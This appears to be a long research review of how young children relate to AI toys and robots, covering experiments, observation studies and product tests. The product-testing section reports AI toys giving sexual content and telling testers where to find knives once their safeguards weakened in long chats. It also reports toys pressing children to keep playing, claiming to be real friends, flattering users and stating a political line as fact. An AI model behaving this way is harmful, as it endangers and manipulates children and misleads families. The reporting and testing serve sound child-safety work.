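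Pretence also makes the children's answers hard to interpret. The researchers presented Fluffo as a fictional character who lived in the nearby mountains. A five-year-old who says that Fluffo can be sad may mean it the way a bear in a picture book can be sad, but the questionnaire would record the answer as a belief.

Kim and colleagues also recorded activity in the front of the brain and got usable results from up to 18 children. In an area that helps people think about other minds, children who believed more firmly that Fluffo could see and hear showed more activity when alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (-0.66). Children with more activity when alone with Fluffo also tended to say at the end that they felt more scared. A parent may help a child make sense of an odd conversation partner. But the session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo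 was no longer new, and the children rated their mood only once, after all the sessions. When asked whom they would choose next time, 10 of 20 children chose Fluffo and their parent together, 6 chose Fluffo alone and 3 chose the parent alone.

### What follows from believing in a robot's mind

Experimenters can tell children what a robot is able to do and study how that belief affects them. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, did this in three studies with 287 children aged 6 to 9. They showed the children pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour. They described one as able to understand, remember and choose (a mind), one as able to feel happiness, sadness and love (a heart), one as able to feel hunger, pain and tiredness (a body), and a fourth as able to do none of these things.

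The table gives average ratings from the second study, in which 96 children answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| The robot has | Want it as a friend | Nice | Want to learn from it | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mind | 2.03 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.28 |
| A heart | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| A body | 1.75 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| None of these | 1.27 | 1.56 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

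Children were more attracted to a robot as a friend if it had any kind of inner life. Compared with the robot that had none, the effect was *d* = 0.70 for a mind, 0.64 for a heart and 0.47 for a body. Children found the feeling robot the nicest and the thinking robot clearly the smartest (*d* = 1.25 against the robot with no inner life). They still had some wish to befriend the robot with no inner life, even though they had just heard that it could not feel or understand anything, so children can evidently like a machine without believing that it has a mind.

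Children from about age seven rated the feeling robot as nicer but less smart than the thinking one. Six-year-olds did not reliably distinguish between the two. Older children were also less keen to befriend any of the robots.

The third study tested trust in 96 children. For 48 of them, two robots gave different names to an unfamiliar object, and each child said which name was right. From age seven and a half, children sided with the thinking robot over the feeling robot more often than chance. Younger children showed no clear preference. The other 48 chose which robot to copy in how generously they shared toys, stickers and cookies, and showed no clear preference at any age. This study described the robots more loosely than the second did and didn't check that children had understood the descriptions, so its null results are less certain.

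If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a six-year-old may not yet understand that a toy can seem loving and still be a poor source of facts. But these children were judging robots in pictures, based on an adult's description. The results show how children use a belief about a robot's mind, not whether a talking toy would lead them to form that belief.

### Telling children the truth about a robot

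Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have used the Nao robot to test several ways of correcting children's ideas about machines. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) worked with 144 children aged 8 and 9, some of whom learned that the robot had no intelligence, self-awareness or emotions. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi summarise this line of research as showing that such information made children see the robot as less like themselves.

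It is less clear whether this also changes children's relationship with the robot. For *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some of 168 children aged 7 to 10 see that a person was operating the robot. These children thought the robot was less independent and less human-like, but felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. In *Transparent robots* (2023), the same researchers had the robot itself tell children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. This could lower both closeness and trust, partly because the children then saw the robot as less human-like.

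The two results may be compatible. Children who discover that a person is controlling the robot have good reason to keep feeling close and trusting what they hear, because somebody really is talking to them, but this reason is missing when the robot tells them it has no feelings. The second case is closer to an AI toy, and it suggests that plain statements like this can have some effect on primary-school children, though they may not prevent attachment. The University of Amsterdam (2021), describing van Straten's doctoral thesis, notes that children may become friends with robots even when they understand that robots are not alive.

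*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s published between 2022 and 2025. In eight of them, children similarly knew that a chatbot was a program but treated it as a social being anyway. A child might explain that humans had programmed it, then ask it for its favourite colour or whether it felt happy. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness" and interpret it as a willing suspension of disbelief, that is, as pretending. The children could equally have been responding socially without thinking, or testing what the program would say.

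Children sometimes explained chatbot faults in human terms, saying that a silent chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or dead. Ten studies found that children readily treated a talking tree, emu, lagoon or cartoon animal as having a mind. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that good conversation may be enough to make children see a mind in a chatbot, and that making it look like a machine would therefore do little to discourage them. That seems plausible for AI toys, though many of these characters also had voices or expressive cartoon faces, which could have contributed.

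The review found no evidence that children under about six recognise a chatbot's disclaimers, such as a reminder that it is an AI. Only two of the 35 studies reported such recognition, both in older children, so the gap may reflect a lack of research on the youngest. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a four-year-old will understand a disclaimer because a nine-year-old does.

### Does having an imaginary friend protect a child?

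Children with imaginary friends might be easier to mislead about machines because they are used to treating unlikely things as having minds, or harder to mislead because they practise separating pretence from fact every day.

Some evidence supports the first possibility. *Imagining Others' Minds* asked 90 children, aged 5, 7 and 9, whether a television has feelings, whether a robot knows what it is, and similar questions about cars, computers, mountains and the wind. The 19 children with invisible friends attributed more of a mind to technology and nature than the 46 with toy companions did, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, after adjustment for age and how often they pretended. Children who played with their invisible friends most scored highest. Children who pretended to be a wider range of people, animals and machines also scored higher.

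The paper treats these answers as sincere because the researchers asked for them directly. But the children as a whole were sceptical, averaging only 0.59 for technology and nature, compared with 1.53 for animals. The idea that a robot has self-knowledge was among the more popular, at 1.2 for five-year-olds and 0.9 for nine-year-olds. The study was correlational, and the scale did not cover any machine the child had talked to.

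Taylor and colleagues, however, found that four-year-olds with imaginary companions told fantasy from reality as well as other children did. The two results don't conflict, because a child can know that her invisible friend is pretend and still think that a robot knows what it is. Together they suggest that children with invisible friends are slightly more inclined to see minds in machines, but no more likely to mistake their own inventions for reality. No experiment described here tested whether these children trust a talking toy more than other children do, or find it harder to give up a mistaken idea about it.

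Their practice may also be of limited use with an AI bear. A child can tell that her invisible friend is pretend partly because she remembers making him up. She knows she did not make up what the bear said, so that clue is missing or even misleading. Children with toy companions, which look most like AI toys, gave technology and nature the lowest scores of the three groups compared, so they may be at less risk than children with invisible friends.

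### A chatbot that talks like a friend

The closest test of how a chatbot should describe itself involved adolescents, so it provides little evidence about a five-year-old with a toy. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed two short written conversations to 284 young people aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. In both, a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas in a group project, and a chatbot suggested talking to the group again. One chatbot wrote like a friend, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other, which the researchers call transparent, said that AI doesn't experience feelings and referred to what many students go through.

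Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 adolescents did not want to talk to either. Parents, choosing for their children, were more cautious, but 53% still preferred the friend-like version, while 29% preferred the transparent one.

| Adolescents' rating, 1 to 5 | Friend-like | Transparent | Effect size (partial η²) | Reliable difference? |
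|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.250 | Yes |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.040 | Yes |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.021 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.011 | No |

(Partial η² is the share of the variation, after other influences in the analysis are set aside, that goes with the chatbot's style.)

Kim and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be open about its limits and still seem about as helpful. However, average helpfulness ratings fell by 0.41 points with the transparent style, more than trust ratings did, although only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The analyses adjusted for different background characteristics, which may explain why the larger drop was not significant. The transparent style may still make a chatbot seem less helpful.

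The adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships (46.6 versus 51.9), more stress (55.8 versus 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 versus 44.9) than those who preferred the transparent one. On these scales, 50 is the population average and 10 is one standard deviation. They also had worse relationships with other young people than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Parent-reported symptoms of depression did not differ reliably.

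The adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot made up two thirds of the sample, and their anxiety was close to the national average. The 35 or so who chose the transparent chatbot were the unusual group, calmer than most people their age. The paper concludes that the friendly style has a special appeal to vulnerable adolescents, but it may be more accurate to say that it appeals to ordinary adolescents and that a small, relaxed minority can do without it. The study also can't show whether distress leads young people to prefer friend-like chatbots or whether using them adds to the distress, and 58% of these adolescents had already tried an AI companion app.

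Nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot. The two conversations also differed in more than honesty. The friend-like chatbot was warm and spoke as "I", while the transparent one was rather stiff and cited research. The student described a day as "awful" in one conversation but said it "wasn't good" in the other. The adolescents may have turned down the transparent chatbot because of its stiffness rather than its candour. A third chatbot, as warm as the first and as frank about its lack of feelings as the second, would have helped to separate these explanations.

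## Observations of children playing with AI toys

Most machines in the experiments above followed a script or relied on a hidden operator. In 2026, three research teams published recordings of children talking with characters that ran on language models. Two used toys that were already on sale.

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson filmed 14 young children with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes their project as the first systematic study of how such toys may influence development up to age five. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues observed eight older children with Gabbo and two other Curio toys. Xiao and colleagues built ToyTalk, a website where children configured talking versions of familiar toys.

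| | Cambridge | Washington | ToyTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 14, aged 3 to 5 | 8, aged 6 to 11 | 76, aged 7 to 9 |
| Companion | Gabbo | Gabbo, Grem and Grok | The child's own design, on a screen |
| Setting | Children's centres in London | A university design group | Summer school at five US schools |
| Main records | Video, interviews and drawings | 262 minutes of video, conversation logs and comics | 5,405 messages and every version of the settings |

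None of the teams gave the children a silent toy for comparison, so the studies can't show how the children would have played without the AI. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found only seven studies of such toys for children aged five and under, and little or no evidence on how the toys affect development.

### Gabbo and the youngest children

Goodacre and Gibson worked with Babyzone, an early-years charity, and focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. After each play session, they interviewed the child and a parent, and the child drew pictures to help the conversation. The sessions lasted 6 to 15 minutes, according to the careers site AcademicJobs.

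Most of the children liked Gabbo. Some hugged and kissed it and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the paper on these sessions, also reports that the children were curious about what the toy could perceive and wanted other people to join in.

Goodacre cautions that the affection might reflect a vivid imagination. Children also kiss ordinary teddy bears, and those in Kahn and colleagues' experiment petted and hugged a stuffed dog about as often as a robot one, so the affection doesn't show that the children thought Gabbo had feelings. An early-years practitioner was still worried about children having a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't".

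Gabbo was bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, calls the girl Evie and says she also tried to put Gabbo to bed. The toy told her it never got tired and was always ready for more fun. This is probably the bedtime reply Spichak describes.

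The change of subject may have disrupted Evie's game more than the refusal did. If the toy had asked for help opening the present, Evie would have had to decide what was inside.

The toy also responded poorly to feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard him and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot", then proposed to keep the fun going. The researchers note that this may have suggested to the child that his sadness was unimportant.

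The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) describes the best-known incident, in which five-year-old Charlotte chatted happily with Gabbo about her family and a heart she had drawn, and offered it a couple of kisses. When she then said, "Gabbo, I love you," the toy replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Mishearing is unlikely, because the conversation had been fluent until then. Restin attributes the cold reply to the language model's safety filter, a feature meant to protect children.

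Ordinary conversation also went wrong. Restin reports that children could not interrupt Gabbo because it did not listen while it was speaking, yet it sometimes cut them off when they paused for a second mid-thought. Gabbo also had trouble telling speakers apart, which made it hard for anyone else to join the game. The design magazine Dezeen reports that it sometimes confused a parent's voice with the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated.

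Some play did work. Charlotte, for example, got Gabbo to join an imaginary spaceship race. The toy suggested a countdown and began with "Three". She continued with "Two, one", and it finished with "Blast off!"

Goodacre's main worry is that children will confide in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. At least one child in the study told Gabbo about feeling sad, so it is plausible that children will confide in a toy. The study does not show that they go to their parents less often as a result. Showing that would require observing children at home over weeks.

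### Hopes for language, doubts about friendship

Goodacre and Gibson also surveyed early-years practitioners and held focus groups and workshops, some of which included 19 leaders of children's charities. According to AcademicJobs, 39 practitioners answered the survey. Of those surveyed, 69% said the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children.

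Most parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. One parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the paper on the consultation, reports that people working in the sector could see a role for the toys in language but thought it inappropriate for them to act as friends. They also feared for children's privacy and safety, and worried that any benefits would reach only families who could afford the toys.

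It is reasonable to hope that Gabbo helps children's language, but the study didn't measure language. Children who learned maths with Dora talked more about maths when her replies fitted what they had said, and Gabbo's replies often didn't fit. Children get some practice at making themselves understood when a toy talks over them and mishears them, but perhaps not the kind of practice their parents wanted.

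It may also be hard to separate language practice from friendship. Charlotte was practicing conversation when she told Gabbo about her family, and the same conversation led to "I love you".

### What a sample of 14 can show

Goodacre and Gibson deliberately kept their study to 14 children so that they could watch closely. A study of this size can show that something happens, such as the toy answering "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines. It is much weaker evidence of how often something happens, and particularly weak evidence that something doesn't happen.

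Suppose that none of the 14 children became distressed when the session ended. If a share *p* of all children would react that way, the chance of seeing no cases among 14 is (1 − *p*)¹⁴. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

Even if none of the 14 children in the study became distressed, up to about 19% of children in general might. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 31% for the eight children in Washington and 4% for the 76 who used ToyTalk. If exactly one of the 14 children reacted in some way, such as by suggesting hide-and-seek, up to about 30% of children in general might do the same.

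These bounds are optimistic because they assume that the researchers picked children at random and that a child prone to a reaction would show it during the session. Neither assumption is likely to hold. The children came from particular places, and those who used ToyTalk did so in class, where they could copy one another. A child who would grow dependent on a toy over six months would probably show no sign of it in 15 minutes. Filming more children for 15 minutes each would not solve this problem.

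### From curiosity to hostile play

The children in Dangol and colleagues' study belonged to a group that regularly designs technology with adult researchers. They knew the adults well and had practice giving their opinions of products. In two sessions in October 2025, groups of two or three played freely with Gabbo, Grem or a plush rocket called Grok, and the children completed comic strips about AI toys.

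The children began by getting to know the toys as they might a new classmate, asking for each toy's name, birthday and favourite colour. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and Ivy hugged it. (All names are pseudonyms.) Logan counted three things they had learned about it, but Ivy corrected him because they also knew it had never heard of Taylor Swift. Elias tickled a toy's toes and was disappointed that it didn't laugh.

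The toys then began to frustrate the children. The facilitators had explained that saying "go to sleep" would stop a toy. Elias tried "Go to bed" and then asked his toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting activities. He later complained that it hadn't listened to him "like 26 million times". When Nina asked Grem for a story, it either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. She shook it, asked whether it was awake and decided that it did not work. When children asked for music, one toy sent them to Curio's app, which Joon and Malik called advertising.

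The children persisted, repeating themselves, speaking louder, holding the toy closer and banging it on the head. Elias and Owen tried telling it, "Stop. You're arrested." When that failed too, they followed one of the toy's suggestions and asked for a joke, which everyone briefly enjoyed together.

The children also tested how clever the toys were. Joon asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when the toy couldn't work it out. Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". But the toys failed to recognize teasing. When Elias told one that he was in college and it was in pre-K (the American year before kindergarten), it cheerfully suggested having fun in pre-K. Asked whether it had chocolate on its face, it replied, "my favorite candy is you."

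Some of the play then turned hostile, a progression summarized in the title of UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026). Children called the toys ugly and dumb, and Ivy joked about throwing one into the ocean. Logan accused one of being evil. When it denied this, he asked whether that was what an evil person would say, and it replied, "You got me there." Joon said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, which misinterpreted this as "killing rocks" and carried on playing. The paper does not say how many children were hostile, but its examples involve at least four of the eight.

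Dangol and colleagues argue that the toys encouraged the insults by answering them with praise or apologies, so the children learned that insults had no consequences and went further. That may be part of the explanation, but the study had no toy that objected to insults for comparison. Other explanations are possible. The children were annoyed with toys that had ignored them for some time, and they were also performing for one another with joking insults such as "you're in pre-K."

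Children are also rough with silent toys, such as the stuffed dog in Kahn and colleagues' experiment, but those toys don't praise them for it. By Winnicott's standard, it was good that the Curio toys did not retaliate but bad that they gave way to everything. It is too early to conclude that these children were learning to be unkind, because nobody checked whether they treated other children or toys differently afterwards.

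### What the children wanted from the toys

Most of the children's design ideas would have made the toys more responsive. Elias wanted them to laugh when tickled. Logan wanted to see how one would draw. Owen put Gabbo and Grok side by side so they could talk to each other, but each produced isolated remarks. Ivy wished Gabbo had a phone number so it could talk to the children at any time.

The comic strips made the children more cautious, because the researchers had designed all seven stories around something going wrong. In one, a toy reveals a child's secret to her family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy and then putting it in the bin. Ivy thought it should apologise, and planned to leave it alone in the playroom and tell it no more secrets. In another, a toy forgets a girl's friends and asks for a paid subscription to extend its memory. Sofia accepted the toy's excuse but questioned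 whether she needed to pay $4.99 a month. When a toy forgot a story, Ivy kept prompting it until it got the story right, while Joon threw it into the sea and wrote that Grok was overpriced.

Sofia's answer is the most worrying of these because she treated the toy as someone with a say in the price. Her comic turns the maker's charge into a disagreement between her and her toy.

Curio's toys appear in both the Cambridge and Washington studies. In *AI toys for young children need tighter rules, researchers warn*, a BBC report reproduced by MyJoyOnline, the company says it builds them around parental permission, transparency and control. On its blog, Curio cites the Washington study and accepts that design choices matter more for these toys than for something that sits on a shelf.

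### Children as designers

Children in the ToyTalk study could choose what sort of character to talk to. In the first week of the workshop, they filled in a profile of a familiar toy, and in the second, they used the profile to configure and test a talking version. Xiao and colleagues could identify the toy in 71 cases: 33 stuffed animals, 11 vehicles, 10 characters from films and other media, 9 objects such as a tennis ball or a guitar, and 8 dolls.

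| What children chose | Children (of 71) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Role** | | |
| Helping or caring for people | 29 | 41% |
| Company and emotional support | 16 | 23% |
| Play, entertainment or adventure | 16 | 23% |
| Fantastic powers | 8 | 11% |
| Unclear | 2 | 3% |
| **Personality** (could be several) | | |
| Warm, kind or happy | 48 | 68% |
| Playful or funny | 29 | 41% |
| Bold or energetic | 17 | 24% |
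| Calm or gentle | 16 | 23% |
| Shy or careful | 11 | 15% |
| **Rules** (could be several) | | |
| Be polite and don't bully | 41 | 58% |
| Don't hurt people | 27 | 38% |

Some of the children's ideas stayed close to the toy's usual function, such as a guitar that would play when someone was sad, while others, such as a tennis ball that could fly, did not. Children seldom asked for intelligence or knowledge, qualities that toymakers like to advertise.

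The wording of the activity probably influenced the results. The profile included a question about the toy's "special job", which invites helpful answers, and banks of words to choose from. The children were also at school, where they are used to writing down rules about being kind. Left to themselves, children invent imaginary friends who boss them about and put yogurt in their hair. The ToyTalk results are decent evidence that children of this age can say what they want from a talking toy, but may make those wishes look more virtuous than they are.

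### How children tested their own toys

Once their toys could talk, the children questioned them persistently. Of 2,539 messages from 68 children, 1,541 tested the toy in some way. About a third of these were about who the toy was, another third about what it knew, 21% about what it could do, and 9% about its memory. Only 4% were about the relationship, such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?", but 24 of the 68 children sent at least one message of this kind.

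For their lessons, the children had read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* and were supposed to check the toys' answers against it, so the number of factual questions is weak evidence of what they would ask at home. Their questions about friendship are better evidence because they were unrelated to the book.

Nineteen children tried to trick their toys with false statements. One claimed that the caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday, and the toy replied that it was Tuesday. The child changed the toy's rules so that it should correct mistakes, then repeated the claim. The toy rejected the claim both times, so even a small model does not always agree with a child.

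Many children also kept creating the character while they talked. In 103 messages, 27 children told the toy something about itself or their relationship with it. One wrote "my name is Isabella your name is Mia" and came back the next day to ask the toy its name, which it answered correctly. Another built up the name Stitch Hawaii McCauley over several turns and gave Stitch a sister. Children do something similar with imaginary friends and silent toys, where a bear has a sister if the child says it does.

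### Why so few changed the settings

Xiao and colleagues identified 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy's behaviour clearly departed from what the child expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot or contradicted something about itself or the child. In 12 it misunderstood, ignored or refused the child, in 7 it got facts wrong, and in 3 the unexpected behaviour concerned its abilities or limits.

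Children could open the settings at any time, but they changed them and went back to test the toy in only three episodes. In 48 episodes, they corrected or reminded the toy in conversation, for example by telling it "Your name is Will". When one toy refused a request to cheer a child up, the child told it, "listen yes you can." Five episodes ended with the child giving up.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that children saw a mistake as something to sort out with the toy rather than as a fault in the system behind it. Talking was also quicker than opening a menu. Sometimes the settings were not the problem. One child had set the toy's purpose as being a fisherman, but the toy said it wasn't one. The child rewrote the purpose and asked again without success, then rewrote it once more. When a correct setting has already failed, a child has little reason to think that retyping it will help.

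Children readily used the settings to create a character, but during play they expected to change it by speaking. Menu settings therefore give a child little control over an AI toy when a game goes wrong.

Some of the problems were specific to ToyTalk. It ran on a small model with 3 billion parameters, which received only the last 12 messages and a summary of earlier ones. Teachers could also make the system insert false facts for a lesson about AI mistakes, so the factual errors in particular are not a fair measure of how often such toys make mistakes.

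### Which failures would a better toy remove?

A child's game can collapse because of the microphone or the toy's character, and the cause determines which of these problems will disappear as the products improve. The table is an interpretation of the incidents, since none of the researchers tested a toy with only one fault repaired.

| What happened | Likely cause | Would better technology solve it? |
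|---|---|---|
| Gabbo misheard "I'm sad" | Speech recognition | Largely, but the toy would still have to choose a reply |
| Toys talked over children and ignored "Go to bed" | Turn-taking and a fixed command | Yes |
| A parent's voice passed for the child's | Telling speakers apart | Largely |
| "I love you" brought a reminder about guidelines | Probably the safety filter | It would remove the wording, but not the question of what to say |
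| ToyTalk characters forgot their names | A small model with a short memory | Largely |
| Gabbo could not open an imaginary present | The model or its instructions | Probably, if the maker wanted a toy that pretends |
| Gabbo never got tired, and other toys promoted an app | The character and product its maker chose | No, because the maker has to decide differently |
| A toy chose its own birthday and favourite number | The toy supplies its own words | No |

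Speech recognition has improved a great deal. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites an earlier system that got 57.8% of words wrong with children aged three to five in preschool classrooms. Newer systems get about 15% to 18% wrong in similar settings, although noisy homes remain difficult. Even at 15%, more than half of all five-word sentences would contain an error if errors were spread evenly. Still, a toy that mishears "I'm sad" in 2026 may well recognize it correctly in a few years.

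ToyTalk shows that better speech recognition would not be enough, because its users could type and their toys still did not stay in character. One child had given a toy shark a job at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the child asked it for a burger, the shark evidently recognized the subject, but it told a joke about a burger instead of playing its role.

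Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row describes an exchange in which nothing went wrong. When Joon asked Grok when its birthday was, it said August 28 and proposed a rocket party, and he went on to ask about its friends' birthdays. A girl with a silent bear has to choose its birthday herself, but Grok would tell her its own. Better technology would make such exchanges smoother and more frequent.

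### Would a fluent toy be better for imaginative play?

A fluent toy would spoil fewer games. It could accept Evie's present, go to bed when she told it to and sell the burger. If Vygotsky was right about the value of a more capable partner, this would benefit children, perhaps especially those who find it hard to join in with others. For *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten American parents. The parents imagined that AI could open role play to more children, or help parents take part themselves.

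The same parents worried that children would lose imagination and creativity. They were reacting to a described idea and two storyboards, so their answers are not evidence of harm, but the observations give the worry some support. In the ToyTalk study, the toy supplied much of the story in one of the better stretches of pretend play in any of the studies. The child invented the job at the restaurant and then mostly asked questions. The shark said it was at work with Mr Krabs, the restaurant's owner, and when the child asked where he was, it said he was probably in his office counting his treasure.

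The clumsy toys, by contrast, left children plenty to do. Elias pretended to be a college student and then a police officer while his toy failed to follow along. Joon put Grok in timeout for not listening. The boys made up these games themselves, though the games may not be what parents hope to see. A toy that played along properly might have taken the games further, or it might have suggested its own fun adventure before the boys thought of anything.

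Children would also use a fluent toy more. Nina decided that hers did not work, and a child who decides the same at home will probably play with something else. Today's faults limit how much time an AI toy can take from other play, and better products will remove that limit. The three studies may therefore exaggerate how frustrating such toys will be and understate how much of a child's own pretending they could replace.

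The effect on imagination probably depends on who introduces the new ideas. Oh and colleagues cite an observational study of 32 children aged three to seven in which sounds and images helped the children give objects new meanings and agree on a pretend scene, but sometimes made quarrels worse. The sounds and images added material to the game and left the children to decide what it meant. A fluent toy that asked Evie what was in the box would do something similar, and would be better than Gabbo's refusal or its change of subject. If the toy exclaimed over the lovely red scarf inside, she would have less to imagine, though she might enjoy it just as much.

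## Product tests, family surveys and reported cases

Researchers who film children with a toy have to wait for it to go wrong, while product testers are adults who try to make that happen. Testers can ask a toy where the knives are or keep it talking for an hour, which nobody would ask a four-year-old to do. These tests are a good way to find out what a toy is capable of saying, but they can't show how hearing it affects a child, because no children take part.

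### The bear that failed and was fixed

The US PIRG Education Fund's annual report on dangerous toys usually covers hazards such as parts that a child could swallow. According to Giella, it first included AI toys in 2025. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists the four toys: Curio's Grok rocket, the Miko 3 robot, a small plastic robot called Robot MINI, and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singaporean company FoloToy. All were sold for children aged 3 to 12. One could not hold an internet connection, which left three to test (New Statesman, 2025).

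All three toys told the testers where in a house to find things like matches, knives and plastic bags, according to the PIRG report quoted in TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears*. Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* quotes PIRG as seeing a worrying pattern in all three when conversations lasted between ten minutes and an hour.

Kumma was the worst of the toys. New Statesman writes that all three working toys would discuss sexually explicit material, but FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG as attributing the long sexual conversations to one toy, which also brought up ideas the testers had not mentioned. The National (2025) reports that some of these conversations lasted more than ten minutes.

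None of these tests shows why safeguards weaken, but the way the toys work suggests a possible reason. After half an hour, the maker's instructions may be only a small part of the text the language model is extending, and a model tends to continue in the direction a conversation has taken. A filter that checks one reply at a time can also miss gradual drift.

FoloToy's chief executive, Wang Le, objected that PIRG's testers "used some words children would not use", according to eNCA's *AI toys look for bright side after troubled start*. R.J. Cross of PIRG said in The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* that very basic prompts were enough. Both may be right. In Cross's account, the testers asked where they could find a match, and the bear apparently interpreted this as a question about dating and recommended dating apps. When they pressed it, the bear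 listed several, including one for people with sexual fetishes, and so introduced a word from that app's name that turned out to trigger explicit talk. A six-year-old might well ask about a match but would be much less likely to press for a list of apps.

OpenAI, whose model Kumma used, suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, carried out a safety audit and moved to a more advanced OpenAI model. By December 2025, PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained how to light a match. When PIRG tested it again in November 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, Daily Voice reports. The result shows that a company can fix publicized failures, but it doesn't prove that Kumma handles unanticipated questions safely,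 because FoloToy had a fair idea by then of what PIRG would ask.

### The 2026 tests

PIRG's 2026 report covered seven toys. Two of them, a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters again became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three. The bunny had also failed in 2025, and Alilo then promised a rigorous review. PIRG judged that any fixes Alilo had made were not enough.

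Two of the seven toys failed, whereas all three working toys had said where to find dangerous objects the year before. This is weak evidence of progress, because PIRG tested a different set of toys and seven is a small part of the market.

PIRG also found that the Grok rocket and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The Ropet toy unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that is supposed to prevent this.

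The BBC tested a teddy sold for children as young as three. When a tester asked how babies were made, the bear replied as though somebody had mentioned suicide. TechRadar says it apparently misheard the question. If so, a stricter filter would not prevent the error, because the reply was already cautious and the fault was in recognising speech. Nobody could establish who makes the bear, according to *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026), so it is unclear who would fix the problem. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

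NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* also reports a political failure, in which a toy from the company Miriat repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and called it an established fact. A parent listening for rude words would miss this, but it may matter, because in the experiment described earlier a talking doll changed children's answers to moral questions. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in 2026 NBC also coaxed a plush cat into describing historical atrocities in graphic detail.

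These tests have affected what families can buy more than any of the developmental research has. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged. Tangermann reports that Amazon removed dozens of toys after the PIRG and NBC tests.

### Toys that object when a child leaves

How a toy responds when a child wants to stop playing may matter more for her development than whether it will discuss knives, because she will want to stop every day. In PIRG's 2025 tests, two toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving.

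Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found similar behaviour in Bondu, the stuffed dinosaur, and in Miko 3. When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it produced several follow-up messages to regain the tester's attention. When a tester mentioned using it too much, it replied, "I'm real as your friend." Miko 3 agreed to talk all night. Another time, it played a song nobody had asked for. When the tester pressed the stop button, Miko 3 suggested checking with a grown-up and twice resumed the song.

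The Miko song is probably a fault rather than a tactic. Bondu's follow-ups are harder to excuse. Common Sense Media notes that they use up a monthly allowance, after which the family has to pay. The follow-ups are also close to the opposite of the presence Winnicott thought a child needs in order to learn to be alone.

The toys' declarations of affection are weaker evidence, because the testers often expressed affection first. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) gives "I really look forward to our chats" as an example of what the toys said. In an exchange with Miko 3 published by Common Sense Media, the tester tells the robot "I love you" and then says this same line, and Miko returns the compliment. The exchange is good evidence of sycophancy, but it doesn't show that Miko would have talked this way to a child who only wanted a joke.

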